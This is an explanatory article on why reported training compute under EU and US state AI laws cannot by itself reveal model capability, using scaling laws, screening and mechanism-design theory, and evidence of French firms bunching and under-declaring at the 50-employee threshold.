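# Why reported training compute alone cannot reveal what an AI model can do

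## What compute rules ask developers to report

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Since 2023, governments have used this count to decide which AI models to oversee. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Lawmakers care about capability, meaning what a trained model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. They use compute as a proxy because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Compute predicts capability only roughly, though, and a developer knows far better than any regulator how well it does so for its own models.

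### How training uses up compute

A language model is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the stage that builds the model's general abilities, the developer runs a huge amount of text through it, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (the forward pass). The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to make the prediction slightly better (the backward pass). Over trillions of tokens, the parameters come to encode grammar, facts and a good deal of problem-solving ability. Later stages adapt the model through fine-tuning, which uses narrower data, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model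 for good results on tasks.

Because each token costs about the same amount of arithmetic, a developer can estimate the total on paper. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for a common kind of language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One of the Commission's worked examples has 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer can also start from the machines:

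C = N × L × H × U

Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reached in practice. One of the European Commission's examples used 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 of those chips a little over three weeks.

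### Why more compute has tended to bring more capability

Researchers track pretraining with a number, the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. When they train a series of models with more parameters, more data and more compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve. This regularity is a scaling law, and in its simplest form loss falls as a power of compute:

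L(C) = a × C^(−α)

The constants a and α depend on the developer's model design, data and training method. Many versions of the formula add a minimum loss, since no model can predict text perfectly. The exponent α is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% cut. Another 11% cut would take ten times as much compute again.

Modest falls in loss have come with large gains in what models can do, but those gains are harder to predict than the loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early, smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, since a test that gives no credit for a nearly right answer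 hides gradual progress. Under either explanation, a regulator that knows the training recipe can predict loss from compute fairly well, but capability less well.

A better training recipe lowers a model's loss at every level of training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute, relative to a reference method. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

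Suppose developer X trains a model with the reference method, which has an efficiency of 1, and uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its effective compute is also 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Developer Y trains a model with a method three times as efficient, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP, for an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Other things equal, Y's model is more capable, but a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only X's.

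### The European Union: a presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The company that puts the model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, has duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties.

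*Article 51* of the EU AI Act places a model in the more heavily regulated tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the field advances. The test is formally one of capability, with training compute as evidence. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

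In practice, according to the Commission's guidelines, a provider must send a notice only if it crosses the compute threshold, or a related threshold for companies that modify someone else's model, until the Commission adopts further criteria. On that reading, a provider that matched the best models in the world using 8 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to send one.

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider to give notice within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing before a large run starts, so the notice can be due before there is a finished model to test. It must include the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and the estimation method. The total includes pretraining, the generation of non-public synthetic data and fine-tuning, but excludes some of the computing used for RL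 and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Providers may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. An honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 could therefore correspond to a true count of 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add details of the model's design, data processing and training techniques. It does not accept planned safeguards as an argument, and the heavier duties continue to apply while it decides.

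At this point in the procedure, a developer has a reason to volunteer what it knows about its own efficiency, but only if it can show that it got little out of its compute. A developer that got unusually good results gains nothing by mentioning it.

The Act relies on designation to cover strong models below the compute threshold. Once the Commission has noticed such a model, it can place the model in the heavier tier on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by Prighter, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission also lists capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools.

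The Commission must also amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to do so. The figure was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Under Recital 111 of the Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. When the Commission explains its choice of the lower 10^23 threshold in the guidelines, it concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

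*Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers in the heavier tier to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

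### The American states: a line at 10^26

The higher American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a briefing by the law firm Fenwick & West from before the order was revoked, gives the threshold for reporting to the federal government as 10^26 operations. It also cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that a training run of that size would cost $70 million to $100 million. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, but by then the same threshold had appeared in state bills.

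California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

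Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage these risks, summarise the results for each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

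California's statute does not include the compute figure in any of its lists of what developers must publish or report. Developers determine for themselves whether they have passed 10^26 operations and must act on the result, but the public sees at most the resulting paperwork. European providers, by contrast, have to report a number.

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) now closely follows California's law. The original version, signed in December 2025, used compute to define large developers as well as models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the March 2026 amendment replaced the developer definition with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The 10^26 threshold for models did not change. Unlike California, New York requires large developers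 to file a disclosure statement with the state every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026, with the same compute threshold and revenue test. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the main addition, a yearly audit by an outside party. The act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028.

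### Who knows what

Private information, in the economist's sense, is what a developer knows and the regulator cannot observe. A developer knows its compute, often more precisely than the 30% margin of error the Commission allows. It also knows its training recipe, the quality of its data, the loss throughout training and its internal test scores. Before a big run starts, it can usually forecast the result from smaller runs.

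The European regulator receives the compute estimate by default but must request much of the other information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must, on request, supply documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data and computational resources. This documentation describes the factors behind algorithmic efficiency but does not give a figure for it, so a small team has to work out what the details imply. Californian officials receive incident reports and risk summaries, which are more directly relevant to danger but include no compute figure that officials could compare across companies.

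Competitors know their own methods and can test any publicly released model, but they learn little about models that another developer keeps for internal use. European law protects trade secrets in providers' submissions, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The public has the least information. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require the list to include their compute. Outside researchers supply some of the missing information. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which by June 2025 had found 33 models from 12 developers with known training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. Such a count misses any model whose developer discloses nothing about it.

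Debates about compute rules often confuse whether a report is honest with whether it is a useful guide to capability. Ensuring honesty is largely a matter of checking reports. An inspector with access to chip purchase records, cloud invoices and electricity bills can calculate training compute from the hardware used and compare the result with a calculation from parameters and tokens. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists the ability to verify compute after training as an advantage of regulating it. Verification is harder in California, where a developer that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold files nothing. The state's law does require its Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review of the definitions, whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered.

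Accurate compute reports can still rank models in the wrong order, and better auditing would not fix that. If an inspector confirmed that developer X used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and developer Y used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a regulator who ranked their models by those figures would still put X's first, even though it is the weaker model.

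## Why the same reported compute can come from very different models

Developer X used more compute than developer Y and ended up with the weaker model. That example took the two amounts of compute as given, but developers choose how much to buy, and their choices can reflect what they know. A company that expects little from a training run will not pay for a big one. A regulator could therefore infer a developer's efficiency from the size of its run if developers differed in only one hidden respect, but not if they differed in two.

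### One choice and two hidden facts

Suppose a developer has algorithmic efficiency A and trains with compute C, so its effective compute is A × C. Suppose its revenue from the finished model is v√(AC). Here v is the developer's commercial value, meaning how much it can earn from a given level of capability. A company with hundreds of millions of existing customers has a high v, and one with a few research clients has a low v. The square root builds in diminishing returns, since four times the effective compute brings only twice the revenue. To keep the numbers small, let C = 1 stand for some large amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, and measure money in the price of that amount. The developer then picks C to maximise

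profit = v√(AC) − C

It should keep adding compute for as long as the last unit earns more than it costs. The last unit earns v√A / (2√C), which shrinks as C grows, and it costs 1. Setting the two equal gives the developer's best choice, marked with a star:

C* = v²A / 4

If everyone knows v, the regulator can solve this equation for A. When v is 2, for example, C* equals A, so a developer that reports 3 units of compute must have an efficiency of 3 and an effective compute of 9. An honest compute report would therefore be enough for the regulator to turn any limit on capability into an exact limit on compute.

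Now let v be private too. A developer with v = 2 and A = 1 chooses 4 × 1 / 4 = 1 unit of compute. A developer with v = 1 and A = 4 chooses 1 × 4 / 4 = 1 unit as well. Both report truthfully, and the reports are identical, but the first model has an effective compute of 1 and the second has 4. Many other developers would file the same report:

| Commercial value v | Efficiency A | Chosen compute C* | Effective compute |
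|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 1 | 16 |

Among developers with equal compute, the one with the weakest business has the strongest model, because a company with few customers would not train at that scale unless its methods were unusually good. The table also shows that a regulator who could estimate v to within a factor of two would know effective compute to within a factor of four.

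Knowing revenue as well as compute does not help in this example. Each developer in the table earns 2 and spends 1, because with this formula revenue at the best choice is always twice the compute. The American states combine their compute threshold with a revenue test, which is a sensible way to spare small companies, but here officials would learn nothing more about capability from the revenue figure.

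### Why a menu of rules does not separate them

Economists call the full set of private facts about a developer its type, which here is the pair v and A. An insurer that cannot see who drives carefully can offer a cheap policy with a large excess and an expensive one with none, and let drivers sort themselves by choosing. This is called screening. A regulator could screen developers by letting them choose between staying under a compute limit with no duties and training as much as they like with duties that cost a fixed amount F.

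For the two developers in the example, the attempt fails. Write s for v√A, and the profit formula becomes

profit = s√C − C − F

Commercial value and efficiency now appear only in s, which is 2 for both developers, so both put the same value on every combination of compute and duties. If the limit is 0.64, each would make 2 × 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.96 by accepting it. Without the limit, each would make 1 − F, where F is the cost of the duties. Both accept the duties when F is 0.03 and the limit when F is 0.05. At exactly 0.04, the two options are worth the same to each developer, so their choices could differ only by chance. Adding more options to the menu or charging for each unit of compute wouldn't make the developers choose differently, because both would still rank every option in the same order.

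Asking developers for A doesn't solve the regulator's problem if the answer can lead only to a compute limit or a fixed set of duties. If answering "4" brings heavier duties than answering "1", both developers will answer "1".

A rule is incentive compatible if each developer does best by reporting its true type or acting on it. In this example, every incentive-compatible rule built from compute and fixed duties either treats the two developers alike or leaves both of them indifferent. A cleverer questionnaire would not help, because the revelation principle implies that some incentive-compatible rule can achieve anything that a rule can achieve when people respond strategically. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to AI systems. A duty that became more burdensome as capability rose would fall more heavily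 on the more efficient developer, which is one argument for testing models directly.

### What changes with a different revenue curve

The two developers tie exactly because of the square root. Any other power of effective compute would also produce ties, though between different pairs of developers. With most curves that aren't powers, the two developers would no longer tie. The regulator would still have one equation with two unknowns, so each choice of C would leave a curve of possible types, but a menu may then separate some of them.

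Suppose a developer buys C units of compute at a price of 1 each and earns revenue of v × ln(1 + AC), where ln is the natural logarithm and AC is effective compute. Its most profitable choice is C* = v − 1/A. A developer with v = 2 and A = 1 chooses 1 unit, and so does a developer with v = 1.25 and A = 4, but their effective compute is 1 and 4. Now suppose a regulator lets each developer choose between a compute limit of 0.5 without duties and no limit with duties that cost 0.1. The limit would reduce the first developer's profit by about 0.075, which is less than the cost of the duties, so it accepts the limit. The limit would reduce the second developer's profit by about 0.139, so it accepts the duties and trains with 1 unit. The regulator can tell from these choices which developer is more capable.

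A third developer, with v = 1.1 and A = 10, would also take the duties and train at 1. Its effective compute is 10, but the regulator can't tell it apart from the developer with an effective compute of 4 by their choices. The menu divides the curve of possible types into two parts, and the regulator learns only which part each developer is on.

The regulator would also have to know the shape of the revenue curve to interpret the choices correctly. With the logarithm, the extra revenue from a further unit of effective compute falls at an increasing percentage rate as models improve. If that rate decreased instead, the sorting would reverse, and the less capable developer would accept the duties. Developers know much more than officials do about what their customers will pay for a better model, so the shape of the curve is partly private information.

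### Stopping just short of a threshold

So far we have assumed that developers choose their compute freely. A law might instead impose duties costing F on the developer of any model trained with more than T units of compute. Some developers whose free choice C* under the square-root formula is above T would then have a reason to choose differently.

If it trains at C*, its revenue is 2C* and its compute costs C*, so after paying for the duties it keeps

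C* − F

If it stops at T, it avoids the duties. Its s equals 2√C*, so its revenue is 2√(C*T), and it keeps

2√(C*T) − T

Subtracting the second amount from the first leaves (√C* − √T)² − F. The developer therefore stops at the threshold when

(√C* − √T)² < F

If T = 1 and F = 0.04, the square root of C* must be less than 1.2 for a developer to stop at the threshold, so every developer that would otherwise have used between 1 and 1.44 units uses 1. Economists call this bunching. Different types of developer make the same choice, so they can no longer be distinguished by it. A chart of training runs would show a spike at the threshold and no runs between 1 and 1.44.

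The range is wide because a developer loses little profit by training with somewhat less compute than its best choice. Without a rule, the developer at the top of the range would use 1.44 units and make a profit of 1.44. If it cuts its compute by 31%, to the threshold of 1 unit, its profit falls only to 1.40. Avoiding a duty that costs 4% of a threshold-sized run can therefore justify giving up almost a third of the compute. Based on Jack Clark's rough estimate of the cost of a 10^26 run, 4% would be about $3 million to $4 million. Even a duty costing 1% would lead developers that wanted up to 1.21 units to stay at the threshold.

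A threshold therefore makes reported compute less informative about efficiency, even when everyone knows v. Without the threshold, a report of 1 unit with v = 2 implies an efficiency of exactly 1. With the threshold, the efficiency could be anywhere between 1 and 1.44. If v = 1, that range is 4 to 5.76.

Actual laws make F smaller for some developers. Small companies in California have fewer duties, and a large company that has already written a safety framework for one model does not need to write a new one for the next. The example best fits a company about to cross the threshold for the first time.

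### Muddled information

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in two hidden ways. Each person has a natural action, which is what they would do if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can push their action higher. An observer sees only the action they take and wants to learn their natural action. In the model, as the stakes rise, the observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. The paper's applications include credit scoring, school testing and web search, where a website may rank well because it is relevant or because its owner is good at pleasing search engines.

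Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, put this into a formula:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is the action the observer sees, η is the natural action, and γ is gaming ability. The number β is how strongly the observer's decision responds to x, and m is how easy the action is to manipulate in general. When β is zero, nobody games and x equals η. As β rises, more of the variation in x comes from γ.

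Observers can sometimes still learn from an action that people are gaming. If people who deserve a better decision also find it easier to take the higher action, which economists call the single-crossing condition, each type settles on a different action and the observer can tell them all apart. A hard degree can therefore reveal ability even when students take it only to impress employers. The condition fails when the ability to game varies separately from what people deserve, as *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) also notes about algorithmic decisions.

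Frankel and Kartik advise responding less strongly to data that people can manipulate. In one illustration, an observer who ignores gaming starts by giving the data a weight of β = 1. People adjust, the observer re-estimates β, and the process repeats until β settles at 0.7. Committing to 0.6 would give more accurate decisions, even though re-estimating at that point would give 0.75. The formula gives almost the same numbers in a simple case. If η and γ vary equally and independently and m is 1, β settles at 0.68, while the best β is 0.59. Choosing 0.59 cuts the average squared error by about 9%.

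The same logic applies to a compute threshold, except that developers want their reported figure to be lower. A threshold is also an extreme case of a rule that responds strongly to the figure, since one extra operation can trigger the whole set of duties. Frankel and Kartik analyse rules that change gradually. If the fixed duties in the example were replaced by duties costing 4% of the price of compute, every developer would train with about 7.5% less compute than it otherwise would. Developers would not bunch at one level of compute, and their order would stay the same.

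The gradual rule still would not tell the two original developers apart, because both would now report about 0.925 units. In Frankel and Kartik's theory, the observer learns everything it wants to know once the stakes are removed, but removing them would not fix compute reports. Even with honest reporting, a regulator that attached no consequences to compute would receive the same figure from a developer with an effective compute of 1 and a developer with an effective compute of 4.

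*Muddled Information* also warns that showing people's actions to additional observers can make those actions less informative to the observers who could already see them. If several governments attached duties to the same compute figure, a developer would have more reason to keep it low. Investors who took a large training run as a sign of ambition would give the developer a reason to raise it. Either incentive would weaken the link between the figure and what the developer would have done without an audience.

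### What French firms did at 50 employees

Economists have looked for bunching at other legal thresholds. The best-known case is in France, where a firm takes on many new duties when it reaches 50 employees. These include setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with its own budget, sharing profits with staff, and following stricter rules on collective dismissals. Garicano, LeLarge and Van Reenen (2013), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, counted 416 French manufacturing firms with exactly 49 employees and 160 with exactly 50.

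Garicano and colleagues' explanation has the same structure as the compute example. A manager compares the profit from staying at 49 workers with the profit from growing to the best larger size and paying the extra costs. In a June 2016 revision, they work through a case that also uses a square root. The duties add 1% to labour costs, plus a fixed amount equal to 7% of one worker's wage. A firm whose best size under these duties is 60 workers would pay about two-thirds of one worker's wage for them in total, which is enough to leave no firms between 49 and 60 workers.

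In the real data, the excess of firms began at about 46 employees, and some firms were just above the threshold, which the economists attributed mainly to errors in measuring employment. They estimated that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would, and that the whole economy lost 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

These figures come mainly from the headcounts that firms declare on their tax returns. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the headcounts from social security records, which list every job with its start and end dates. It used the same definition of firm size as the tax form, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues concluded that many firms had grown past 50 and declared a smaller number.

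Two patterns indicate that firms were not simply making honest mistakes. The share of firms that under-declared rose from about 50% to about 70% right at the threshold, where under-declaring starts to benefit them. The share that under-declared by exactly one employee jumped at 50 employees, and the share that under-declared by two jumped at 51.

The false figures also affected which firms had works councils. The proportion of firms with one jumped from around 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when the actual headcount did. In the working paper behind the brief, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) explain that firms got away with this because the legal headcount is complicated to calculate, unions and employees cannot see the data, and there are in practice no penalties for a false declaration. Firms that under-declared went on to grow about as fast as similar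 firms that did not.

Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data. They found a fainter jump there and noted that one version of the data left out almost a quarter of jobs. Their cost estimates changed little, because the estimates depend mostly on the number of firms at all sizes above 50, not only on the spike. But Askenazy and colleagues have stronger evidence on the spike itself, because they counted the same thing as the tax form and found that the errors grew exactly where firms gained from them.

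Compute rules could produce either kind of bunching, since a developer could train a smaller model, or train the model it wanted and report a smaller number. Europe's 30% margin for estimates leaves some room for underreporting, because a provider could choose the lowest of several defensible methods. False reports are more harmful to a regulator trying to learn about capability, because the developer's effective compute stays as high as it would have been without the rule. They are also easier to correct. French officials already had payroll records that contradicted the declarations, and a regulator with chip and cloud records could make the same comparison for a training run.

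### Whether AI developers have done the same

No public evidence shows that any AI developer has deliberately kept a model under a compute threshold. The most relevant disclosure came on 4 December 2026 from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Some of these models had used much less, and some had advanced the state of the art.

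This account does not fit well with developers deliberately staying under the threshold. A developer trying to escape the duties would stop just below it, since using even less compute would reduce capability without avoiding any more duties, yet some of the models were well below it. Anthropic has also asked since June for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which McCandlish expects to affect his company more than most others. He did not describe the threshold as a reason for the size of any training run.

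His statement does not settle the matter, because he gave no figure for any single model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, noted that if only "most" models stayed under 10^26, the largest could still have used more. If they did, Anthropic already bears most of the burden of crossing that threshold and has less reason to keep its other models below it.

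In the worked example, a developer gains nothing by admitting to high efficiency. Real companies, however, want to impress customers and investors as well as satisfy regulators, and Anthropic volunteered that it believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. That claim was easy to make, since McCandlish put no number on the difference and acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other companies' training data.

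Outsiders would struggle to detect bunching below a compute threshold. Developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes there that laboratories rarely share such data either. The French studies also had a very large population to work with, about 200,000 manufacturing firms in the case of Garicano and colleagues, whereas Epoch AI's count of the largest AI models included only a few dozen, too few to show a convincing spike. An investigator would learn more from a company's internal planning documents, which would show whether anyone had cut a training run to fit under the threshold.

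## What economic theory says about screening on several private facts

Economists developed much of the theory of screening to help regulate monopolies, such as electricity and water companies, which know their own costs and customers better than regulators do. A company with one private fact will usually reveal it if the regulator makes honesty profitable. When the company has two or more private facts, the regulator generally learns less.

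### One unknown cost

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, studied a firm whose costs the regulator cannot see. The firm reports a cost, and the regulator sets a price and a subsidy that depend on the report. The regulator maximises a weighted sum of consumers' gains and the firm's profit, without forcing the firm to make a loss or giving it a reason to lie.

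Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, analyze a version with only two possible costs. Suppose each unit costs the firm either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and customers buy 10 − p units at price p. Suppose also that the regulator cares only about consumers, who pay for any subsidy and receive any tax. The units consumers buy are worth (10 − p)²/2 more to them than they pay for them.

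A regulator that knew the cost would set the price equal to it. Consumers would gain 32 from a low-cost firm and 18 from a high-cost firm, an average of 25. If the regulator does not know the cost, a low-cost firm can claim that its cost is 4, sell 6 units at a price of 4 and make a profit of 12. To get an honest report, the regulator has to pay the low-cost firm at least 12 for admitting that its cost is 2. Economists call this payment an information rent because the firm earns it only by knowing something the regulator doesn't.

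Baron and Myerson's solution makes it less profitable for a low-cost firm to overstate its cost. If a firm that reports a cost of 4 has to charge 6, it sells only 4 units. A low-cost firm would then gain only 8 by lying, so the regulator can pay it 8 instead of 12 to report truthfully. The regulator taxes away the high-cost firm's profit at the higher price.

| Rule | Price if cost is 2 | Price if cost is 4 | Low-cost firm's profit | Consumers' average gain |
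|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows the cost | 2 | 4 | 0 | 25 |
| Price equals reported cost, with a payment for honesty | 2 | 4 | 12 | 19 |
| Baron and Myerson's rule | 2 | 6 | 8 | 20 |

The general formula for the high-cost firm's price is

p_H = c_H + [φ / (1 − φ)] × (1 − α) × (c_H − c_L)

Here c_H and c_L are the high and low costs, φ is the probability that the firm has the low cost, and α is the weight the regulator gives to profit, which is 0 in the example. The regulator deliberately sets too high a price for the high-cost firm so that it can pay the low-cost firm less. If the low cost were three times as likely as the high cost, the formula would give a price of 10, at which nobody buys, so the regulator would in effect close the high-cost firm.

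The rule works because a low-cost firm makes 2 more than a high-cost firm on every unit it sells, whatever the price, so it will accept a smaller payment in return for selling more. This is called the single-crossing condition because, if you draw for each type the combinations of output and payment it finds equally good, the curves for any two types cross at most once. The condition puts the types in a fixed order, which simplifies the regulator's work. With ten types there are 90 possible lies, since each type could claim to be any of the other nine. Rochet and Stole (2003), in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, explain that under single crossing the designer usually has to worry about only nine of them, in which a type imitates its neighbour in that order.

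Baron and Myerson considered only rules that ask the firm for its cost and make honesty its best policy. Economists had established in the 1970s, with the revelation principle, that a regulator can do no better with a more complicated rule. Each type of firm would respond to the complicated rule in the way that suited it best. The regulator could instead ask the firm for its type and give each type the outcome it would have reached under that rule. A firm would gain nothing by lying, because it would get another type's outcome, which it could have had under the complicated rule by imitating that type and had chosen not to.

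### Two private facts and one choice

Laffont, Maskin and Rochet (1987), in *Optimal Nonlinear Pricing with Two-Dimensional Characteristics*, studied a seller with one product whose customers differ in two ways. In Rochet and Stole's account of the problem, a customer values q units at

θ₁q − ½θ₂q²

where θ₁ is roughly the value of the first unit and θ₂ is how fast the value of further units falls. The seller sees only how much each customer buys.

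If the price is 2 per unit, a customer with θ₁ = 10 and θ₂ = 1 buys 8 units, because the next one would be worth less than 2. A customer with θ₁ = 18 and θ₂ = 2 also buys 8 units. The first customer values the 8 units at 48 and the second at 80. Anyone for whom θ₁ − 8θ₂ equals 2 makes the same choice. A different price schedule would group the customers differently, but many types would still buy each quantity.

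The seller can still find its most profitable prices. To price the eighth unit, it only needs to know how many customers would buy that unit at each possible price. Whether a customer buys it at a given price depends on θ₁ − 8θ₂, not on the two facts separately. For one common distribution of θ₁, Rochet and Stole show that the best mark-up does not depend on θ₂. The seller can set these prices without telling customers apart, though it would earn more if it could do so and charge each one accordingly.

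Lewis and Sappington (1988) applied similar reasoning to a regulated firm that has private information about both its costs and the demand for its product. In Rochet and Stole's version, the firm sells x − p units at a cost of c each and knows both x and c. The regulator sees only the price and pays the firm an amount T(p) that depends on it. The firm's profit is

(x − p)(p − c) + T(p) = (x + c)p − p² − xc + T(p)

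The price is multiplied only by the sum x + c, so this sum alone determines which price the firm prefers. A firm with x = 10 and c = 2 and a firm with x = 8 and c = 4 both have a sum of 12, so they rank the prices in the same order whatever payments the regulator offers, just as the two developers with equal compute reports ranked every combination of compute and duties alike. Without payments, both firms charge 6, but the first makes a profit of 16 and the second makes 4.

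The regulator has one way to tell these two firms apart, because a firm can refuse to operate. If the regulator imposes a tax of 10 on any firm that charges 6, the more profitable firm will pay it and the other will close.

Lewis and Sappington reduced the problem to one dimension by working with the average cost of all the firms that make the same choice. *Optimal regulation with unknown demand and cost functions* (Armstrong, 1999) identified a difficulty with their analysis and proposed a different formulation. Armstrong and Sappington cite that paper when they explain that, if private facts vary continuously, a regulator generally does best to close some firms to reduce the profits of others. The average cost behind a given price then depends on which firms remain, which in turn depends on the payments. The regulator therefore can't calculate the averages before choosing the payments.

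### Why it can pay to exclude the weakest types

In 1996 Armstrong showed that a seller whose customers have several private tastes will typically set terms that leave some customers buying nothing. Rochet and Stole explain why, and their argument applies to a simple example. A seller has an item that costs nothing to make, and each buyer values it at the sum of two private tastes, each spread evenly between 1 and 2.

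At a price of 2, everyone buys. If the seller raises the price by 0.1, it loses only the 0.5% of buyers who are near the bottom on both tastes, and it earns 0.1 more from everyone else. The best price is about 2.39, which excludes 7.5% of buyers. If the item's value depended on a single taste and were spread evenly between 2 and 4, the same increase would lose 5% of buyers, and the best price would be exactly 2, which excludes nobody.

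Excluding some buyers is profitable in the example with two tastes because few people are near the bottom on both. Rochet and Stole point out that this depends more on how types are distributed than on the number of private facts. If the two tastes are related so that their sum is evenly spread, the seller may have no reason to exclude anyone.

### Bunching with as many instruments as private facts

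Observing more quantities might not solve the regulator's problem. Rochet and Choné's *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening* (1998) examines a seller whose product has as many adjustable qualities as its buyers have private tastes. If the seller priced each version at cost, buyers with different tastes would all choose different versions. But the paper finds that, except in special cases, a profit-maximizing seller will sell the same version to groups of buyers with different tastes. When buyers have only one private taste, reasonable assumptions about how they are distributed rule out this bunching.

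Their explanation involves buyers at the edge of the range of tastes. Suppose each taste runs from 2 to 3. One buyer values a unit of the first quality at 3 and a unit of the second at 2, and another buyer values them at 2 and 3. Each has the lowest possible taste for one quality, and the seller would like to leave them no gain from buying. A third buyer, with tastes of 2.5 and 2.5, is halfway between them and has the lowest taste for neither quality, so the seller would like to offer this buyer something attractive.

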